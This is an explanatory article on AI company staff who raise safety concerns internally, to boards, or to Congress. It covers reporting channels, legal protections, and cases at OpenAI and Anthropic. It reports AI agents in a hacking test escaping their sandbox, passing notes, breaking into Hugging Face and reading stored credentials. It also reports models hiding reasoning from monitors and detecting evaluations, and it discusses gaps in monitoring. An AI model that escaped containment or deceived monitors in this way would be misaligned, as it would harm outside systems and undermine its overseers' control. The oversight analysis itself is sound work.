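# Whistleblowing and appeals to Congress by AI company staff over unsafe acceleration

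## The people, the concern and the possible recipients

AI company whistleblowers are current or former staff who disclose dangerous or wrongful conduct to someone who can act on it. Often their concern is that the company will train, test or release a model before its safeguards are ready. The employee who raises this concern is typically a safety lead, whose job is to assess or reduce a model's risks. Safety leads commission tests, read the results and advise on whether a model is ready. Executives usually set the dates, so a safety lead who thinks a date is too early has to persuade someone else to change it.

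Two OpenAI employees were in roughly this position some months before July 2026, when the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the two e-mailed top executives to say the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives, who had release deadlines to meet, ignored the warning. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

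Two terms recur in such disputes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; several laws define the category by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes it as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

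### Signs of unsafe acceleration

Unsafe acceleration means training, testing or releasing AI models faster than a company can put the necessary safeguards in place. In general terms, the charge is easy to make but hard to check, because every developer moves fast and most safety teams would like more time. It is easier to check when an insider can point to something observable, such as shortened or skipped tests, models running without monitoring or containment, or a published commitment that the company has missed or rewritten.

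Press reports describe testers getting less time to evaluate new models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of its later model o3 only days. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now have days where they used to have weeks. These sources are mostly unnamed people describing their own working conditions. Shorter testing need not be worse if the tools have improved, but it is not clear that they have improved enough. The same testers face models that are too capable for the standard benchmarks, that cheat, and that can detect when they are being evaluated.

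Containment means keeping a model under test away from the internet and other people's systems, and monitoring means watching what it does during the test. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Even where monitoring exists, it may not work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading cover story for the people checking it. A company could then truthfully report that it monitors its models, even if its safety lead could rightly object that the monitoring is no longer enough.

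A rewritten commitment is the easiest sign to document, because anyone can compare the two versions, but it is also easy to read too much into. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an initially negative view of the change, mainly because it makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, and a more favorable view after a closer reading. Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards, and it had added risk reports and a list of safety goals, though the goals are not binding and the reports rely largely on the company's own word. In a later revision Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. This does not commit it to pausing, so a safety lead who had planned to hold the company to its earlier promise can no longer do so.

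### What counts as whistleblowing

The most widely used definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli. They define it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to act.

Near and Miceli's account of whistleblowing fits a safety lead rather well. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice they object to, so they must tell someone who has it. They may hold an oversight role, such as internal auditor, in which reporting trouble is part of the job, though others may still press them to keep quiet. The recipient may also be inside the company. Some scholars of the time counted only disclosures to outsiders as whistleblowing, but Near and Miceli included internal ones, partly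 because a complaint that bypasses the chain of command already challenges the organisation's authority.

They also treat whistleblowing as a process. An observer decides whether a practice is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the observer. If nothing suitable happens, the observer can begin again with someone else. Escalation means taking the same concern to a recipient with more power or a wider audience after a lower one has not acted.

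Opinion on where a whistleblower should start has shifted. According to *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011), American activists in the 1970s aimed to break through organisational secrecy because they believed society has a right to know about risks to it. In the 1990s, policy makers in some countries came to prefer that employees raise concerns inside the organisation, so that it could remedy the malpractice without a public scandal.

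People often confuse whistleblowing with other things unhappy employees do, such as internal dissent, which is disagreement with a decision the company is entitled to make. Mills describes staff at Anthropic and OpenAI arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Employees can have such arguments without disclosing anything. The distinction isn't always clear, though. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives were dissenting, but by Near and Miceli's definition they may also have been whistleblowing, since they told powerful people about a practice they thought improper.

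Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential material, whatever the material shows. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* recounts that in 2026 the text of a federal AI bill leaked after Anthropic had been circulating it privately, and that critics attacked the company for it. Lobbying is lawful, and the leak exposed a legislative proposal rather than a dangerous model. Employer and employee may also disagree about whether a leak took place. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) reports that the three deny dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. One of the researchers had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator.

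Someone who resigns in protest may or may not explain why. An OpenAI researcher resigned in protest in February 2026, citing ethical concerns, during a week of departures that Axios covered in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Such a resignation shows that an informed person is worried, but it gives others little to act on unless the person adds details.

Lastly, policy advocacy means arguing for rules or restraint in general, which requires no inside information. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead posted that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills notes that the post quoted an essay by the company's chief executive. The post is a striking public statement for an employee to make, but it doesn't identify a model, test or date.

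### What insiders can see

Outsiders judge AI companies mainly by the models they release, but the models that worry staff most are often unreleased. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using an internal model, Model 2, heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own), and that the company had no plans to release it. These facts come from Anthropic's own risk report, in which the company also admitted to less confidence in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities.

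Independent evaluators fill only part of the gap. They need companies' permission to test models, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former evaluator Lawrence Chan told Axios. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, has argued that a badly behaved model will already do harm during training or internal testing, before outside testers would normally see it. Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral about OpenAI, say the company kept at least one such incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

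Unlike these outsiders, employees see the unreleased models, the test results and the schedule. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped build a model can identify its risks. Government is badly placed to catch up. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point to its shortage of qualified technical staff and to the distrust between Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley.

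Insiders can still be wrong. An employee sees only part of a company, and management may know something the employee does not. Wilson and colleagues write that whistleblowers at the aircraft maker Boeing had each seen safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none could tell the whole story. Some of the people who spoke to Mills think researchers can solve the problem of controlling advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. It seems sensible to give insiders' accounts a lot of weight on what the company did, such as how long a test ran or whether anyone was monitoring it. It is harder to judge how dangerous the model is, and people with the same access disagree about it.

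### Dangerous but lawful

Near and Miceli's definition includes illegal, immoral and illegitimate practices. Most whistleblower law protects only reports of illegal ones, though *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) singles out New York as the exception among the states. This limit is the central legal difficulty for a safety lead, because few laws say how long a company must test a model or how closely it must monitor one. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, covers some safety risks, but only those that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

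Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its rivals on a wide range of benchmarks. A routine internal evaluation then shows that, with some jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's restrictions), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law at this point, though after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that applied. An employee who quietly took the results to a government agency before any disaster might therefore have no legal recourse if the company fired them.

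The misrepresentation is probably the part of that story that creates the most legal risk for the company. If the company told the truth about its tests and went ahead anyway, the employee's position would look even worse.

Some employees have tried to get around the gap by treating broken safety promises as fraud on investors. The weakness of this approach, as Wilson and colleagues point out, is that if a company made no public safety commitments and built a very dangerous model, its staff would have nothing to report. A company that removes commitments from its safety framework therefore also reduces what its staff can report. The investor route has become somewhat more useful now that Anthropic is publicly traded, because certain protections cover staff of such companies who report securities violations. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports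 that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

There is a case for keeping protection narrow, because companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. A law that protected every expression of worry might let a disgruntled employee hand those secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold take this point seriously, and favour protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers when employees make them internally or to appropriate officials. Such a rule would probably not cover disclosures to the media or fears of highly speculative future harms. This is a problem for AI safety staff, because some of their gravest concerns are about models that do not exist yet.

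Employees who speak out without legal protection can lose a lot of money. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, and vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. Sayidali and colleagues report that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former AI company employees signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which objected that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

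### Where a concern can go

People who consider reporting want above all to know whether it will do any good. In a survey of US federal employees published in 1981 and cited by Near and Miceli, about 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of their two most important considerations, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Federal employees of that era are only loosely comparable to AI researchers, but both considerations matter when choosing a recipient. The times below are rough estimates.

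| Recipient | What it can compel | How fast it can act | Confidentiality the discloser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Changes to the team's own tests and tasks; seldom the release date | Hours to days | Little, since the manager knows who spoke, but the matter stays in the company |
| Safety committee or officer | Whatever the safety framework allows, from a recommendation to a hold on release | Days to weeks | Moderate; better where the company accepts anonymous reports |
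| Board | A delay, an inquiry, a change of chief executive | Days in an emergency; otherwise the next meeting | Limited; executives and company lawyers may learn the name |
| Regulator | Documents, remedies and penalties, if a statute covers the conduct | Months to years | Fairly strong; officials can often receive secrets in confidence |
| Legislator | Nothing alone; a committee can issue a subpoena (an enforceable order to testify or produce documents), normally with the majority's support | Days for a letter; weeks or months for a hearing | Depends on the office's promise; public testimony ends it |
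| Press | Nothing | Days to weeks | Strong if the reporter guards the name; lost if the company traces the source |
| Public | Nothing | Hours | None for a signed post or letter |

Company rules can change the options for reporting internally. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to a designated officer, and in March 2026 Anthropic published an update that also lets employees make informal inquiries. Both channels cover breaches of the company's own policy, so they help less when the complaint is that the policy has become too weak.

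Regulators can be slow. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that handles many retaliation complaints, took nearly four years to investigate one Boeing whistleblower's case, Wilson and colleagues write. That case was a dispute over his treatment, and an agency might move faster on an urgent hazard. Legislators can respond quickly, at least in public. After Mills's article appeared in November 2026, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees concerned, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. But companies may not answer legislators' questions. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about further incidents, one complained that the company was "refusing to tell" them, Koch and colleagues note.

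When a safety lead is worried about an upcoming release, the recipients who can stop it within days all belong to the company, and they may be the people who set the schedule. A regulator with the power to intervene may need months, and by then the model is in use. That makes the press tempting. One AI employee, answering an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, thought that for urgent and significant concerns "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach", but wished for more direct and structured channels. Going to the press also has little legal protection, because the whistleblower exception in federal trade secret law covers confiding in officials or a lawyer, but not in a reporter.

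## Raising a demand inside the company and with its board

A worried safety lead usually starts with managers, safety committees and directors, who hear many concerns, most of them without a clear request. The lead probably has a better chance of changing the schedule by asking for one specific thing, from someone who can grant it, in terms that let everyone check later whether the company did it.

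### How to frame a demand

A demand is easiest to defend when it rests on something the company has already promised, such as a test in its safety framework or a public pledge, but much depends on how the promise is worded. OpenAI launched GPT-4 Omni in May 2024 over some employees' objections to the time frame. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) describes a letter in which Senator Chuck Grassley cited reporting that the company had sped through safety testing, undermining a pledge it made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. The wording of the pledge could not settle the dispute, because it committed companies to test their models before release but set no minimum length for the tests.

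The evidence belongs in the company's own approved systems, such as its ticket tracker or document store. A safety lead who copies test results to a private account gives the company a reason for dismissal that has nothing to do with safety. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information say it was really punishing them for being outspoken (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). But the company controls its approved systems, so an employee who loses the job also loses access to the record. It therefore helps to send the demand to more than one person who is entitled to see it.

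The demand should go to whoever can grant it, and job titles don't reliably show who that is. OpenAI employees told Frenkel and colleagues that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. A safety lead who wrote only to Altman about monitoring might have written to the wrong person.

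The safety lead also needs a written answer by a stated date. If the company agrees to the demand, colleagues can check its answer against the logs. A refusal is nearly as useful if it is signed and gives a reason, because it shows the next recipient that the company understood the request and chose to decline it. If no answer comes by the date, the safety lead can note that in writing and take the same demand one level up.

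In a hypothetical example, a company plans to start a training run on 14 September. Last week its models carried out 40,000 agentic tasks, and an automated monitor read the logs of 24,800 of them (62%). The safety lead could write to the head of research, "I am worried that we don't monitor our agents well enough, and I think we should slow down." The head of research could agree, mention that the monitoring team is hiring, and still start the run as planned.

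A checkable version might read:

> Please do not start the 14 September run until the monitor has covered at least 98% of agent runs for seven days in a row. Last week it covered 62% (see the attached log summary). Please answer in writing by 4 September. If you decide to start below 98%, please tell me who made that decision and what other safeguard will be in place.

At the current volume, monitoring 98% of runs means monitoring 39,200 a week, 14,400 more than now. An engineer can estimate how long it will take to reach that level, and the head of research can weigh the delay against the risk.

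The company could still meet this demand while leaving many of its most dangerous runs unmonitored. Suppose that 1,200 of the 40,000 runs are hacking tests, for which the company has switched off the model's usual safeguards. If it monitored all 38,800 other runs but only 400 of the hacking tests, it would reach exactly 98% with 800 hacking tests unmonitored. A better demand would cover all 1,200 hacking tests and 98% of the other runs. It would also specify who receives an alert, how quickly that person must respond and whether they can stop the run.

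An executive may reasonably ask why the figure is 98% and not 95%, and often there is no very good answer. The safety lead can offer an alternative, such as starting the run on time but without giving the model tools. Some concerns are hard to turn into a percentage. If a model hides its reasoning from the monitor, as some employees told Mills, a company could monitor every run and still miss the behavior that matters. In that case the safety lead could ask for a test of the monitor, in which colleagues plant 50 examples of known bad behavior and count how many it catches.

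### Reporting channels at five developers

A safety lead who fails to persuade managers can turn to the company's formal reporting channel. The best documented is OpenAI's. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) allowed employees to report to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an Integrity Line that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI opened the 24-hour line in April 2024. The company also states that the policy forbids retaliation and that employees have the right to report to government agencies. The number of routes is a little misleading, since managers, human resources staff and company lawyers all ultimately answer to the executives who set release dates.

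OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January 2026, has a section on AI safety concerns and asks employees to come forward even when they are not sure that what they saw amounts to misconduct. This suits a safety lead who objects to haste that breaks no rule. Contract workers must go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that campaigns on AI whistleblowing, judged the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. AIWI had reviewed the old version and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership, so it was partly judging its own suggestions.

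Anthropic built its channel around its safety framework. The officer in charge of the framework took anonymous reports of possible breaches and, under the 2025 version, had to update the board on substantial cases. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to directors. This gives the board a clearer role than a general hotline does, but the officer decides what counts as substantial. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew writes that OpenAI revised its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and suggests that other developers could feel pressure to follow. Competition between developers, which shortens safety tests, may have helped improve their whistleblowing policies.

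Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind staff. It directs them to take concerns to their manager, human resources or a compliance helpline, and it forbids retaliation. Meta also has a company-wide code of conduct. Such codes deal mainly with breaches of law or company policy, so a safety lead who objects to a shortened test has to argue that it violates either. The Chinese developer Alibaba has a similar arrangement, in which concerns go to a compliance officer, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

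US law guarantees staff of listed companies one anonymous route to directors, by requiring the board's audit committee to accept employees' complaints about accounting. The rule covers Google's parent company and Meta, but it is of little use to someone complaining about an unmonitored test.

xAI has disclosed the least of the five. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company stated that it had a whistleblowing policy and kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is an odd reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own employees. Publication lets recruits read the policy before they join and lets lawyers point out its gaps. California law now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but a company can have a channel without its staff trusting it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI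 employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. A campaign group has some interest in finding this, though it would not be surprising if it were true. Staff cannot learn from a policy whether earlier reports changed anything.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from within, giving staff another group they could take concerns to. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. Under terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee who can only report a conversation would therefore achieve little by talking to Apollo, while one who can say which logs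 to look at might help it establish the information independently.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Executives told the two OpenAI employees who had written to them about monitoring that the tests had to go forward as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time, according to messages that Frenkel and colleagues saw. The employees said that the company added no security protocols afterwards. Staff had also raised concerns about testing for months, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, two employees said, the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

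An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had internal channels for such concerns and recognized "a need to move faster" on security. His reply, as reported, does not dispute the exchange. The New York Times, which published the article, is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the reporters had read the messages. This is therefore one of the better documented cases of an internal warning at an AI company.

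According to the article, the e-mails expressed a worry about whether monitoring was appropriate. The article doesn't mention a threshold or a deadline. A more specific demand might not have moved executives who had already put the release date first, but it would have been harder to answer by pointing to the schedule, and it would have shown a director exactly what the executives had refused.

The incident began as a routine measurement. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, using a set of exercises named ExploitGym. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages. They used it to leave one another notes,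 and they exploited flaws in the store to get onto the internet. They searched there for solutions to the exercises, which led them to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198.

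The company had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes in the package store; used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file | Did not respond at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
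| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Traced an alert to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline after a second alert, closed known holes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July | Followed up an alert on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July |

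Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that they read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

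Outside researchers later found an earlier sign. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and sent the site's servers oddly formatted files, apparently to look for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports his view that catching this in May could have prevented the July break-in, though he and others found no evidence that the earlier attempt succeeded. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged.

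The May observation and the employees' e-mails failed in different ways. Executives read the e-mails and chose speed. The observation failed because of poor communication, since OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' notes was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alerts. A better-framed demand might help in the first case but not in the second, where an internal team had seen the problem and those leaders did not understand it. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

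In that blog post, OpenAI admitted that it already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on the hacking tests from which the agents escaped. It did use the software on many training runs and most internal coding work. This is the closest link between the e-mails and the break-in, because the 98% demand has a similar gap that lets a company report high coverage while leaving out its riskiest runs.

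OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By late October it put the figure at more than 30 hours (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). The company had already used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors, so the replay is an easier test than a new incident would be. An alert also doesn't help if the person on call lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June. Still, a day's notice would have been useful, since the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone.

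The break-in could plausibly have failed, or ended sooner, if executives had acted on the e-mails. This is not certain, because the published account does not specify which tests the two employees had in mind, and executives could have added monitoring somewhere else.

OpenAI has since adopted rules that look a lot like a well-framed demand. Whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, its reasoning must be monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. However, after the newspaper published the story, House Democrats complained that OpenAI had left the employees' warnings out of its 31 August reply to a letter from Representative Greg Casar.

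### Jan Leike and the promise of computing power

Jan Leike's dispute with OpenAI concerned a commitment of computing power. In July 2023 the company set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. AI safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and at AI companies they compete for it with the teams that build products.

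Leike resigned in May 2024. In public posts on 17 May, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had announced his departure days earlier. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Later that month, unnamed sources told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

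The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still said it would make up the difference by the fourth. If the company had promised 5% a year, Leike could have shown after twelve months whether it was keeping the promise. He was also about as senior as a safety lead can be, which suggests that he did not lack access to executives.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

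OpenAI staff have taken security concerns to the board more than once. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employees were telling top leaders and directors that the company's security was lax, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which draws on five people familiar with the matter. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Leopold Aschenbrenner later wrote a memo on security, and he says it was the reason OpenAI fired him instead of only warning him, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

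OpenAI's directors have used their full power only once, in November 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company. Investors such as Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, whose duty was to the organisation's mission. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

The case against him had come largely from inside. Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He wrote another memo criticizing Brockman. Sutskever described all this in 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had used a disappearing e-mail because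 he feared a leak. He conceded that he had known some of it only second-hand.

Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about an AI breakthrough, and *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* later cited the article. Whistleblower Network News' *Reports of Internal Reporting at OpenAI Usher in Opportunity for Employees* adds that, according to Reuters' unnamed sources, the researchers' letter only added to grievances the board already had.

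It is not clear how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's removal. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts can be reconciled, because directors who work elsewhere depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about safety and cannot oversee it if they stop believing him.

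The board's decision lasted less than five days. By 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the removal. Employees also had money at stake, because a pending sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that he would come back under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

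The directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them when they did. But they could not make employees work for his successor, and without employees they would have had little left to govern. A safety lead who appeals to a board should therefore ask whose cooperation the directors would need after acting on the appeal.

The directors also weakened their own case by giving the public a short, vague explanation and telling staff little more. Employees had to choose between a popular leader and an accusation without evidence. The directors might have held out longer if they had published what they knew. A board that only postpones one release asks much less of its staff than one that removes the chief executive, and would probably meet less resistance. This is a guess from a single case, but it is a reason to bring directors a narrow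 demand.

### Safety committees and trusts

In May 2024, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety, the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the company's description of the committee as led by board members and safety leaders from the company. That September, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI made it an independent body with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The Safety Advisory Group, which sits below the committee and is made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to executives.

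This improves on 2023 in at least one way, because a committee that can hold back a single model has an option between doing nothing and dismissing the chief executive. But its power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To guard against that kind of danger, the committee would also need to oversee training and testing and to hear about problems early. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, but by then the harm had happened. Frenkel and colleagues do not report that the two employees' warnings ever reached the committee.

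Anthropic has tried a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of the board. In theory, the directors they choose can resist investors who want a faster release. But the trust is still vulnerable to the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. It cannot stop employees from leaving, and Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

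Google's founders hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Directors at Alphabet or Meta could lose their seats if they blocked a release against the founders' wishes. A safety lead who appeals to the board at any of these three developers is in practice asking the directors to persuade the founders.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, addressed a letter to the new committee and the Safety Advisory Group about a week after losing their jobs. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or to work with outside experts, and that nobody at the company could now tell which conduct was acceptable. The letter gives only their side, but the committee has its own reason to find out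 whether staff are now afraid to talk, because a board committee learns about unreleased models mainly from the people who work on them.

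## Deciding whether to go outside the company

A safety lead whose managers and directors have refused a demand, or let its deadline pass, has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Doing so usually means breaking a promise of confidentiality and going behind colleagues' backs, so it needs a justification. But staying silent can also be wrong. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes it as a possible breach of the natural duty not to harm others. Philosophers have proposed two main ways to decide, one based on preventing harm and the other on avoiding complicity.

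### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. Employees may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

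They have a duty to go public if, in addition:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George's test doesn't require the company to have broken the law, so it covers the lawful dangers that most whistleblower statutes leave out. A safety lead who has followed the advice in the previous section and has a signed refusal from an executive is partway to meeting it.

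De George was writing about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Engineers could crash a Pinto and watch what happened, but a safety lead can rarely say that a model *will* do harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model helps someone kill 10,000 people. That is 200 expected deaths, which is surely serious, but there is a 98% chance that the harm never happens. De George's later wording, which *The De George Criteria* reproduces, is easier to apply because it refers to a substantial threat, though it doesn't settle whether 2% is substantial.

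The requirement to exhaust internal channels is a problem when time is short. If the board next meets in six weeks and the release is in two, an employee who follows the rule can't speak out until a month after the model is released. Some philosophers read De George's conditions as sufficient for justified whistleblowing but not necessary. On that reading, an employee who runs out of time may still be justified in speaking out, but needs another argument to show it.

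The conditions for a duty are harder to meet. Documents can prove that a company cut a test from six weeks to one, but may not prove that the model is dangerous. Strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm is even rarer, because the company might release the model anyway, or a competitor might release a similar one. The later wording requires only a reasonable chance of success, which a safety lead could sometimes show. Even so, De George's test will often permit a safety lead to speak but seldom oblige them to. Awkwardly, the test also makes the duty weakest for unprecedented dangers, where convincing evidence is hardest to get.

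### Davis and complicity

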